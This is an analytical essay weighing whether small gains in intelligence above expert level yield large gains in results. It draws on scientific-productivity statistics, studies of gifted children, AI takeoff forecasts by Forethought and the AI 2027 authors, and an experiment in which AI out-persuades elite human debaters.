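Several replies to the Einstein post concern the results claim. One commenter asked whether it is more likely that capability really increases very quickly around genius level or that people's *relative* achievements do, because only someone at the frontier can be first to a discovery. Einstein may have found so much because he was slightly ahead of everyone else and reached many unsolved problems first. An AI system that overtook the best humans might have the same temporary advantage.

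We can fairly measure Einstein's lead by how long others would have needed to make the same discoveries. By that measure, the example of light quanta supports Towards Keeperhood, because most physicists still rejected them more than fifteen years after Einstein's paper. But commenters noted that Max Planck had already found the formula for the spectrum and introduced quantised energy; they said he did not take his own method seriously enough. Einstein may therefore have been bolder than Planck rather than better at reasoning. Another commenter thought Einstein owed his success to creativity, not raw brainpower, and listed other traits that help, such as a willingness to pursue risky or unfashionable ideas. If that is right, Einstein's achievements aren't evidence of what a small gain in intelligence can do.

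Another objection is that the easy discoveries have already been made. The world has about five times as many people as in 1905, and a far larger share of them go to university. If being as able as Einstein were enough, several people should have had years like his 1905 since then. The commenter who raised this objection concluded that discoveries of the same importance now require more intelligence than they did in Einstein's day. Another commenter replied that other traits, such as boldness, depend on culture and might be rare even among eight billion people, so many discoveries could still be within human reach. Neither offered data. But if the objection is right, an AI system would need to be more intelligent than Einstein to make discoveries as important as his.

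### How unevenly people achieve

The claim about results needs data on many people, because one example can't show how results generally depend on ability. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors who appeared in *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916. The number of authors with N papers fell roughly as 1/N². For every hundred authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two and one with ten. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *The Science of Science*, contrast such publication records with results in sport. In the 100-metre final at the 2016 Olympics, Usain Bolt beat the runner-up by 0.08 seconds, less than 1% of his time.

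Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, reported that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. He proposed that publishing a paper requires eight things: finding a good problem, making progress on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, writing adequately, learning from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with revisions. If output is the product of all eight, a researcher who is 50% better at each will publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

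This is the clearest mechanism by which small advantages could have large effects, but most of Shockley's factors are not intelligence. Determination to submit a paper counts as much as finding a good problem. And if the factors vary independently, only one researcher in 256 is above average in all eight, so the most productive researchers owe their output to a rare combination of strengths. The claim about results holds only if one underlying ability improves most of the factors together.

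The product also has a limit if the factors are chances of success. A researcher who clears each hurdle half the time publishes 0.4% of the projects they start. At 75% per hurdle, they publish 10%, which is the 26-fold gain. But someone at 75% can improve by at most another factor of ten, and someone at 90% by at most a factor of 2.3. Returns would then be steep up to expert level and level off beyond it. Large gains would continue only for factors without a ceiling, such as how many good problems a researcher can think of.

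Shockley's data fitted a lognormal curve, meaning the logarithm of output is normally distributed. Lotka's pattern is a power law, in which very high values are more common than in a lognormal curve. The next table gives output as a multiple of the median person's, assuming that ability alone determines output. It measures ability in standard deviations, as IQ does. The lognormal column assumes that each standard deviation multiplies output by 2.7.

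| Ability (standard deviations above the mean) | Share of people above this level | Output if lognormal | Output if it follows Lotka's power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 7.4 | 22 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 20 | 370 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 55 | 15,800 |

Under the lognormal curve, each step multiplies output by the same amount, including near the top. Under the power law, the multiplier rises with each step, from 7 to 17 to 43, as the results claim requires. But the power law cannot hold all the way up, because it would imply that the top scientists produce tens of thousands of times as much as a typical one. Paul Erdős, perhaps the most prolific mathematician of the twentieth century, published 1,475 papers, which is hundreds of times a typical scientist's output.

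Lotka had too little data to tell a power law from a lognormal curve. Wang and Barabási's chapter *Productivity of a Scientist* shows that a lognormal fits the records of more than three million authors between 1969 and 2004. *Leaky Pipelines*, an online essay about processes in which every step can fail, adds that researchers often announce power laws without carefully comparing them with lognormals. The better evidence therefore favours the lognormal version, in which returns do not become steeper near the top.

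Even the power law would support the results claim only if ability really followed a normal curve. Test-makers scale IQ scores to fit that curve, and one commenter on the Einstein post saw no strong reason to expect ability to follow it at the upper end. If the most able people are much further apart than their ranks suggest, large differences in output may reflect large differences in ability.

### Luck, accumulated advantage and selection

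In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) tested whether a normal curve or a power law better fitted individual performance in 198 samples, covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The power law fitted better in all 54 academic fields and all 42 samples of entertainers, but in only 31 of 42 samples of politicians. In agriculture, a normal curve predicted that about 35 authors would have ten or more papers in the field's top five journals over nine and a half years, but 460 did. Among 3,313 Grammy nominees, a normal curve predicted that five would have more than ten nominations, but 64 did.

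The test did not include a lognormal curve, so it shows that performance is uneven but not that returns grow steeper. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, later distinguished four families of curves and linked each to a different cause. For example, they treat lognormal curves as a sign that people's output grows in proportion to what they have already produced.

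Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, argued that the extreme skew may have come from the measures O'Boyle and Aguinis chose. According to Marritt, in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think it is*, Beck, Beatty and Sackett's key demonstration sampled only the upper tail of a normal curve. Such a sample looks very uneven. Of the people in the top 1%, about 86% are less than three standard deviations above the mean, and the rest form a long, thin tail. O'Boyle and Aguinis selected their researchers in a similar way, counting only those with at least one paper in a top journal.

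However, selection doesn't seem to account for everything. The 25,006 authors in agriculture averaged 1.91 papers each. If the number of authors had fallen by a constant proportion with each additional paper, about 32 would have had ten or more, but 460 did. The tail of a normal curve falls even faster, so selection from a normal distribution would leave most of the 460 unexplained. Some of them may have been heads of large laboratories, since O'Boyle and Aguinis gave every co-author full credit for a paper.

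Readers of *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post about the product model, suggested another cause. Early success brings grants, students and collaborators, who help to produce more papers, which bring more grants. Suppose two equally able researchers start with one grant each, and each new grant goes to one of them with probability proportional to the number they already have. After many rounds, there is a one-in-five chance that one has at least nine times as many grants as the other. Researchers of equal ability can therefore differ greatly in output.

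This explanation suits long careers better than it suits Einstein in 1905, when he had no university post or laboratory. Luck is also a poor explanation for his several major discoveries that year, followed by general relativity a decade later. But people chose Einstein as the example after seeing what he achieved. If output is lognormal, as in the table above, and a field has 10,000 scientists, the most productive will typically lead the second by 20% to 30%. A threefold lead will occur in only about one field in a hundred. Science has had many fields over many generations, so we should expect a few people to have had leads that large and to be well known.

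Paper counts are a poor measure of achievement. Peter Higgs had published only 25 papers when he won the Nobel Prize at 84, and Gregor Mendel published seven in his life. Laboratory technicians in some fields have their names on more than a hundred. Wang and Barabási report that although eminent scientists are usually prolific, most prolific scientists make no lasting contribution.

### Ability measured in childhood

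Publication records contain no independent measure of ability, so they cannot be used to separate the effects of ability from the advantages that success brings. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth includes such a measure. It has followed more than 5,000 people since the early 1970s, most of whom took the SAT, a college admission test, at about age twelve. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains that the study used the SAT because it is hard enough for children of that age to reveal differences among the most able.

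*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell) reports on the study's two earliest groups, who were in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning. About four decades later, 4.1% of them had tenure at a major research university. Of about 320 participants from the top 0.01%, 7.5% had tenure at research-intensive universities at age 38, and 44% had doctorates, compared with 2% of the general population (Vanderbilt University, 2014).

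*When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) looked for the same pattern in a separate programme at Duke University. It covered 259 people who had scored in the top 0.01% before the age of 13, which Medical Xpress (2016) describes as scoring roughly 700 or more in mathematics or 630 or more in the verbal section, out of 800. By age 40, 37% of them had doctorates, 9% held patents, and 4.3% had tenure at research-intensive universities.

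The average person in the top 0.01% is about 1.3 standard deviations, or 19 IQ points, above the average person in the top 1%. Yet people in the top 0.01% were only 1.05 to 1.8 times as likely to have tenure at a research university. The top 1% had roughly ten more years to get tenure, and the groups looked for jobs in different decades, so the true ratio is probably somewhat larger. Even a ratio of two or three would be far below the 26-fold differences in Shockley's example.

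These results contradict the idea that intelligence stops mattering above some level. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, a review of such studies, found no point beyond which greater aptitude stopped making a difference to a wide range of outcomes. But the childhood data don't rule out very steep returns among a handful of people at the very top. Tenure is a yes-or-no outcome, so tenure rates count a brilliant professor the same as an adequate one, and a test at the age of twelve doesn't measure what somebody can do at thirty.

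### Above the human range

Human data are scarcest where the claim about results matters most, because few people work at the level of the best in their field and none work above it. The slope at the upper end of the curve relating ability to results therefore depends on a small number of careers that luck or circumstances could have changed. Extending the curve beyond the best humans means assuming that whatever shaped it among humans, including the supply of unsolved problems and the help of colleagues, would affect a more capable system in the same way.

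An AI system may also differ from all people much more than people differ from one another. Even the most gifted scientist has one body, a few decades of work and 24 hours in a day. A developer can run many copies of a system and give each far more time to think. We cannot learn from human careers what greater intelligence would be worth without those limits, or separate its effect from that of more labour.

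*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* draws on research into human expertise to examine how AI might improve on experts' ability to simulate events in their minds and recognise patterns. It concludes that AI could substantially exceed human intelligence, possibly mastering fields that are now too hard for people. The world's unpredictability limits what any mind can foresee, but the paper finds that this sets no meaningful ceiling in practice. It also finds no useful minimum for how long AI would need to reach a superhuman level.

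## The view that AI research would carry systems far past experts

Many people who expect AI to pass human experts quickly think AI systems will take over AI research, where each improvement would make the next system a better researcher. Systems could then go far past expert level by the same small steps that brought them there, only much faster. This argument does not rely on the example of Einstein or on a threshold between species.

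This argument requires only that smarter systems be more productive at AI research, whatever the returns to intelligence in other fields. The size of that productivity gain is among the least certain numbers in the forecasts, and forecasters include it in different parts of their models.

### The return to research

Eth and Davidson set out the basic case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They suppose that a developer automates all of its AI research and then adds no more computers. Any further progress has to come from software, in which they include algorithms, training data and the tools built around a model.

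They illustrate the loop with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. That doubling allows four researchers to run, and if the following one takes 18 papers, they need four and a half months. Each doubling then takes 50% longer than the last, and progress fizzles out.

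If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. In theory, an endless series of them would fit into eight months. In practice, progress would slow as software approached some physical limit.

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. But the workforce doubles with each software doubling, so progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. The return to research, r, is the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research effort. It is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

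Eth and Davidson can use r alone, without the other two elasticities in the feedback strength, because they measure software by the amount of research labour it supplies, so doubling software doubles research effort by definition. This simplifies the mathematics, but any benefit from smarter researchers must then be counted inside r.

Software could still improve quickly even if each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 32 times as good in ten months. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this with a year of progress in leading AI systems from software and hardware combined. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

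### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The assumption that improvements get harder comes from the economics of growth. During the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while the rate of economic growth stayed roughly constant. A standard explanation is that each proportional improvement in technology takes more research than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) applies this model to many individual technologies.

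An explosion could happen even if new ideas get harder to find, because r depends on how quickly they get harder. For the economy as a whole, income per person has grown more slowly than research effort, which implies an r below 1. For computing hardware, Davidson earlier estimated an r of about 7, meaning that performance per dollar doubled about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, although the true figure may be somewhat lower.

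Researchers can estimate r for AI software before anyone automates AI research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. The best data come from image recognition, where the compute needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

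These numbers leave out several sources of progress, such as better tools around a model and abilities that no earlier system had. Eth and Davidson allow for these and put r at about 1 to 4. But compute was growing in all these fields, and part of the researchers' success may have come from larger experiments. Eth and Davidson lower their range to between 0.5 and 2 if compute is fixed, which includes both the fizzle and the explosion. They think an explosion is fairly likely if nobody acts to prevent it, but they aren't confident either way.

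### From a return to a forecast

Davidson and Houlden turned this argument into a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation begins when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much research labour but no more compute for experiments.

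Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to become between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. This is far below 900 because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and everyone has to wait for experiments. In the simple formula behind the simulation, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or about 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by 30^0.3, or about 2.8, for a combined factor of about 15. In an earlier survey about the same scenario, five AI researchers guessed overall speed-ups from 2 to 20. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median than most of their methods suggested, partly because weaker AI systems will probably have found the easiest improvements already.

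For r, they started from Epoch's estimate for image recognition and adjusted it five times.

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces smarter AI (multiply by 2) | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training (multiply by 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers for which to invent new algorithms (multiply by 9/16) | 1.7 |
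| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits (subtract 0.5) | 1.2 |

The multiplication by 2 represents the returns to intelligence in this model. If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can use the gain to train a smarter system, and the model assumes this brings the same benefit as doubling the number of copies of the old system twice. Davidson and Houlden settled on 2 because small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5.

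The final value of r depends heavily on this number. Without it, the other steps give an r of 0.6, and progress slows from the start. A value of 1.7 raises r to about 1.0, and 2.5 raises it to about 1.5. An appendix to the paper estimates r at 1 to 2, counting only that systems become cheaper to run, not that they become smarter. But that estimate leaves out the last three reductions in the table, which would lower it to between 0.3 and 0.6.

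The paper's estimate of r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that it starts above 1. At the median of 1.2, acceleration is slight. When software doubles, the extra labour makes research about 23% faster, but ideas also become harder to find, which makes it about 16% slower, for a net gain in speed of 3.5%. In the simulation, r also falls steadily as software approaches its limits. At the median settings, it drops below 1 after training has become about 70 times as efficient.

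### How much room is left?

Davidson and Houlden estimate those limits by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10²⁸ calculations, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ during a lifetime of learning. On those assumptions, people would learn about 10,000 times as efficiently as the AI, though Davidson and Houlden allow for anything from a hundred to a million times.

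Human learning is probably far from the best possible. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about a billion data points in 30 years, counting one per second. That is far too little data for its size by the rules developers use to balance a model's size against its data. Human experts also spend most of their time on things other than their subject, often learn it from poor explanations, and can't directly copy what a colleague knows.

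The authors add another 4 to 10 factors of ten for these and other inefficiencies. This brings the total room for improvement to 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. They call this guess especially uncertain. The largest gain in language-model training they cite from Epoch is a hundredfold over three years.

### Three years of progress in one

The simulation gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years will. The chances of the same progress happening within four months are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here includes the usual growth in compute as well as better software. The authors attribute half of recent progress to each, so software has to improve as much as it usually would in six years to produce three years of progress on its own.

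Most of the first result comes from the initial speed-up. If software progress becomes eight times as fast and never accelerates further, a year brings eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. Many fast copies of an expert-level researcher could be enough to produce this speed-up, even if smarter researchers were hardly more useful. Ten years of overall progress in one year requires an average software speed-up of 20, so the initial speed-up has to be very large or progress has to keep accelerating for a long time. Both r and the distance to the limits matter much more for this result.

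One weakness is that the simulation starts with a sudden speed-up, although AI systems will probably help more and more with research before they can do all of it. By the time they can, they would have used up many of the easy improvements. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which the speed-up builds over five years. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, at 59%. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, because this version starts earlier, when returns are higher and software is further from its limits. The results barely changed in another version, in which training new systems takes up part of the gains.

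### How far past the top expert?

Three years separated GPT-2 from the model behind the first ChatGPT, and another three separated that model from o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of 2025. An intelligence explosion would add a similar amount of progress to systems that already match top researchers.

Davidson and Houlden also describe what six years' worth of progress might bring, twice the amount they consider probable. Effective compute, the amount of compute older software would need to achieve the same result, has grown about tenfold a year, so six years' worth means a millionfold increase. They adopt an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that this could provide 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. A company could go from 30,000 top-level AI researchers at 30 times human speed to 30 million at 120 times human speed.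 Each of the 30 million would be ahead of the top human expert by about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one.

How much more an AI system would achieve than the top expert depends on how achievement rises with intelligence. Suppose the top expert achieves three times as much as the median expert, and the AI system leads the top expert by three times the gap in intelligence between those two experts. If each gap of that size multiplies achievement by three, the system achieves 27 times as much as the top expert. If each gap adds a fixed amount, it achieves only three times as much.

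Greenblatt's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in effective compute allows three times as many copies of a system, makes them 25% faster and raises their ability by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession. Six such increases would add about seven standard deviations, so a system that started slightly below the best people in a field would end about six above them. Greenblatt puts the gap between a median researcher at an AI company and the few best at roughly three standard deviations, so the system's lead would be about twice that gap.

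The rule is based partly on exam results. GPT-4 probably had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, and it scored about one human standard deviation higher on several tests. The gain ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT to 1.9 on a calculus exam. Comparing human brain sizes with IQ gives a much larger figure, up to six standard deviations for each tenfold increase, but Greenblatt gives this less weight.

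Greenblatt thinks the rule may overestimate AI progress around the level of the best humans. An alternative rule, in which each tenfold increase improves a system's rank among professionals by a factor of 20, may fit better there, but it seems too slow for levels far above human ability. Both rules relate inputs to capability but don't predict what the added capability achieves. Greenblatt thinks returns in some fields might fall off soon after AI passes the best humans, even if they do not fall off before.

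### A slope for research taste

Other forecasters model greater intelligence directly, through research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. A company's computing power limits how many experiments it can run, so a researcher who chooses better ones makes more progress with the same computers.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used this approach for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about how AI might develop. They assumed that AI could do the work of the best human coders by March 2027 and estimated how long later milestones would take with no increase in training compute.

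| Milestone | Software progress compared with humans alone | Years humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times as fast | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher, as skilled as the best human one | 25 times | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human one | 250 times | 95 | November 2027 |
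| Superintelligence, vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

The jump from 25 to 250 comes from a survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imagined versions of their company, one where every employee was as good as the best and one where every employee was as good as the median. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first company, and 3.25 times as fast if only research taste differed.

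The forecasters then extended this gap above the human range. They defined a superintelligent researcher as one who is ahead of the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median, with each gap multiplying the value of labour by the same factor. If that factor is 3.25, two gaps multiply the value by about 10, and 10 times 25 is 250. If the friends had said 2 instead of 3.25, the result would have been about 100.

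People working alone would need an estimated 19 years to get from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one. If the speed of research rises from 25 to 250 times the human rate over that stretch, the same work takes about four months. The 19-year estimate assumes that people would have needed ten years of research to create an AI system equal to a median researcher, and another five to match the best. Closing that gap would increase cumulative research by half, and the estimate assumes the same increase for each of the next two gaps. If the first gap took ten years instead of five, cumulative research would double each time, and the next two gaps would take 60 years instead of 19.

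Kokotajlo and Lifland have no data from above the human range, so they argue by analogy. A pile of leaves that has lain on a lawn for days will probably last days more, and a pyramid that has stood for millennia will probably last millennia more. Similarly, the best possible human researcher might be about as far above today's best as today's best are above their ordinary colleagues. AI could go further still, because designers can change the size and structure of an artificial mind in ways that human biology does not allow. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this reasoning highly speculative, but they think it would be a strange coincidence if the limit lay exactly at the best person anyone has measured.

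### The later AI Futures model

In December 2025, the same forecasters and their colleagues released a new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It covers the automation of coding, then of research taste, and then a period in which AI systems improve themselves without human researchers. Unlike Forethought's simulation, it allows a company's compute to grow.

In this model, research taste rises exponentially with ability, measured in standard deviations. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from experiments as a median researcher. A researcher nine standard deviations above the median would get about 50 times as much, though the model has an upper limit that reduces figures this high.

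The forecasters checked the shape of this curve with twelve survey responses. In those responses, each standard deviation added about as much between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. Twelve responses are too few to prove much, but they show no sign of returns in AI research getting steeper near the best humans, and they fit the lognormal pattern in scientists' publication records.

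In the model, a fast takeoff therefore depends on AI systems climbing an evenly rising curve quickly, not on the curve being steep at expert level. As taste improves, the same experiments produce more progress, but each further gain also takes more research. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more compute or better coding. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's settings, it occurs in 38% of simulations, and the median simulation takes five years to go from fully automated coding to superintelligence.

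The result is very sensitive to how much taste AI systems gain with each doubling of effective compute. The forecasters adjust the results for things the model leaves out, such as AI that helps to design and make chips. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland raises the estimated chance that superintelligence follows automated coding within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. Lifland's overall median for this step is two years, and Kokotajlo's is one and a half.

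### Is a smarter researcher worth many copies?

In Forethought's model, a smarter AI researcher is equivalent to some number of extra copies of a less capable one. Kokotajlo and Lifland object that for some tasks no number of copies would be enough. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. Likewise, a newer algorithm may reach abilities that an older one could not reach with any amount of compute.

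Kokotajlo and Lifland trace the problem to how researchers usually measure software progress. Researchers measure how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old system. How much more compute the old algorithm would need to match a new system is harder to measure, and the answer could be far larger. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore think that multiplying r by 2 is too little. Their own assumptions imply an r of about 4, compared with Forethought's 1.2. Their estimate depends on the guess that humans would need five years to get from a median AI researcher to one of the best. If it took ten years, r would be about 2.3.

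The estimate of how many extra copies a gain in intelligence is worth could also be too high. Much AI research consists of finding bugs, running variations of an experiment and checking results, and many competent researchers might do this work as well as a few brilliant ones. Studies of human productivity can also overestimate the effect of ability when some of the results came from better colleagues or more resources. If the true multiplier is below about 1.7, r falls below 1 in Forethought's median case.

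Davidson and Houlden accept that their conversion is speculative, and that a single number for capability doesn't capture which new abilities appear. They also acknowledge that they don't model a radically new kind of AI or present methods ceasing to work, so they probably understate the chances of both very fast and very slow outcomes. But they think their broad conclusion holds, partly because the initial speed-up accounts for much of the result.

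### Guesses by a few people

Another objection is that the key inputs are opinions from surveys of only five, eight and twelve people, several of whom know the forecasters. Employees of AI companies have seen their best colleagues at work, but none has seen a company staffed entirely by people that good, let alone by something better.

Different methods can also give very different answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the ways superhuman researchers would speed up AI research and multiplied the estimated gains, which gave a 417-fold speedup. They thought this was too high. Two methods based on surveys gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. The survey-based methods shared some guesses, including the value of making every researcher as good as the best, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

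Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected slower progress than Kokotajlo and Lifland did. Their median estimate for the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher was one year, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for that step ran from about two weeks to 56 years.

The modellers do not claim that their numbers are precise. Davidson and Houlden compare their simulation to a back-of-the-envelope calculation and provide an online version where readers can enter other values. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland said that intuitive judgement is unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. They argue that models are still worth building because a forecaster who relies on intuition makes the same guesses without showing them to anyone.

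The forecasts have changed substantially. Davidson's best guess for r fell from 2 in 2022 to 1.2 in 2025. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, largely because the forecasters expected less help from AI before that point. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, changes in the modelling shifted their views more than new evidence about AI did.

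## The view that returns flatten or other inputs set the pace

Forecasts of a fast takeoff usually assume that more intelligence keeps improving results well above the level of the best human experts. Some critics think the returns diminish around that level, or that trained people already come close to the best possible performance on many tasks. If they are right, small gains in intelligence just above expert level would not have large effects. Other critics can accept that such gains have large effects and still expect slower change. They argue that the need for laboratories, machines and computing power would slow even a brilliant system, or that slightly weaker systems would come first and already have large effects.

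### Diminishing returns at the human frontier

Nearly everyone in this debate expects the returns to intelligence to diminish at some point. Sceptics ask why anyone should be confident that this point is far above the best humans rather than near them.

One sceptical argument is that each gain in intelligence adds less accuracy than the one before. If each unit of extra intelligence halves a system's error rate, accuracy that starts at 50% rises to 75%, then 87.5%, then 93.75%. But each halving also roughly doubles the length of task the system can finish, and on problems it nearly always gets wrong, equal increases in intelligence bring growing gains. Whether returns diminish therefore depends on which tasks matter and how hard they are for the system.

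Another argument is that natural selection should have kept increasing human intelligence until the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, because intelligence is largely why humans dominate other species. Human intelligence might then be close to the level beyond which more would bring little benefit.

The usual reply is that many of these drawbacks apply only to animals. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and a larger brain competes with other organs for food. A developer who wants a larger AI system can buy more chips and electricity. One person's intelligence also benefits others. If someone invents a better trap, the whole group gets more food, but only the inventor has to support a larger brain. Selection on individuals can therefore produce much less intelligence than would be best for the group. Evolution may also have had too little time to increase intelligence further,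 since people have had language for perhaps 50,000 to 150,000 years.

These replies weaken the case for a limit near human level, but they don't show how high the limit is. Some optimists point out that once AI systems become competent in a field, they often go far past people. But much of that lead is in speed and cost. An image generator that finishes in a minute what takes an illustrator three days saves a great deal of labour, whether or not the picture is better.

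Human data provide more direct evidence. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cites a finding that, among the top 3% of earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as income rises. It also cites Lewis Terman's long study of children with IQs above 140, many of whom had only ordinary success. Terman's team had tested two future Nobel laureates and rejected them because their scores were too low.

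This evidence is weaker than it looks. Income at the very top depends heavily on occupation and luck, so a chief executive may earn more than a more able physicist. The cases of the two laureates show that a childhood test can miss people who later do great work, but not that ability stops mattering above some level. The studies of mathematically precocious children found no such plateau.

Kording and Marinescu also point out that research output per researcher has been falling by 8% to 10% a year, even as the number of researchers has grown. But this is evidence about adding researchers of roughly the same ability, and more able ones might still help. They make a partial exception for computing, where patents have become more innovative since the 1980s, and allow that returns may be better when people use machine intelligence to improve machine intelligence. This is a large exception because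 AI research is the field that matters most for takeoff speed.

### Tasks where people may already be near the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that performance on some tasks is limited by chance errors that no amount of skill can remove, and that trained people already come close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

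Such a limit can leave little room for improvement. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, given everything forecasters know. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, and one who says 65% can expect 0.2125. Correcting the second forecast improves the expected score by only about 1%, because the remaining 0.21 is due to chance.

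But such an error is irreducible only if the available information stays the same. Suppose a system reads far more than any team could and learns to distinguish between races in which people would give every favourite a 70% chance. In two thirds of them the favourite has a 95% chance, and in the other third only 20%. The system's expected score falls from 0.21 to 0.085. Small gains in accuracy can also be worth a lot of money when forecasters bet against one another, so profits can still rise steeply while accuracy levels off.

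*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. A fair test of the forecasting prediction would compare AI with trained teams, since a system could beat the average entrant in a tournament without beating those teams. It would also need many questions, so a high place in one tournament is weak evidence. The forecaster who says 65% in the example above gets the better score on three in ten questions, and it would take over a thousand such questions to distinguish the other's advantage clearly from luck.

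*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested persuasion directly, in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers were from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, talked with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated the position again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

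| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They then had another eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them talk to the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Their results improved slightly, but the gain could have been due to chance. In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

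AI clearly outperformed elite debaters, the best people in the study, but by a moderate amount. Its 4.6-point lead over them was only a little larger than their 3.6-point lead over random workers.

The AI's lead also seems to have come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, as Narayanan and Kapoor might have expected. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the restriction and about 12 with it. The number of claims closely tracked how persuasive each group was, and it predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. So the AI's advantage looks more like extra labour than extra intelligence, but developers have no reason to slow their systems down.

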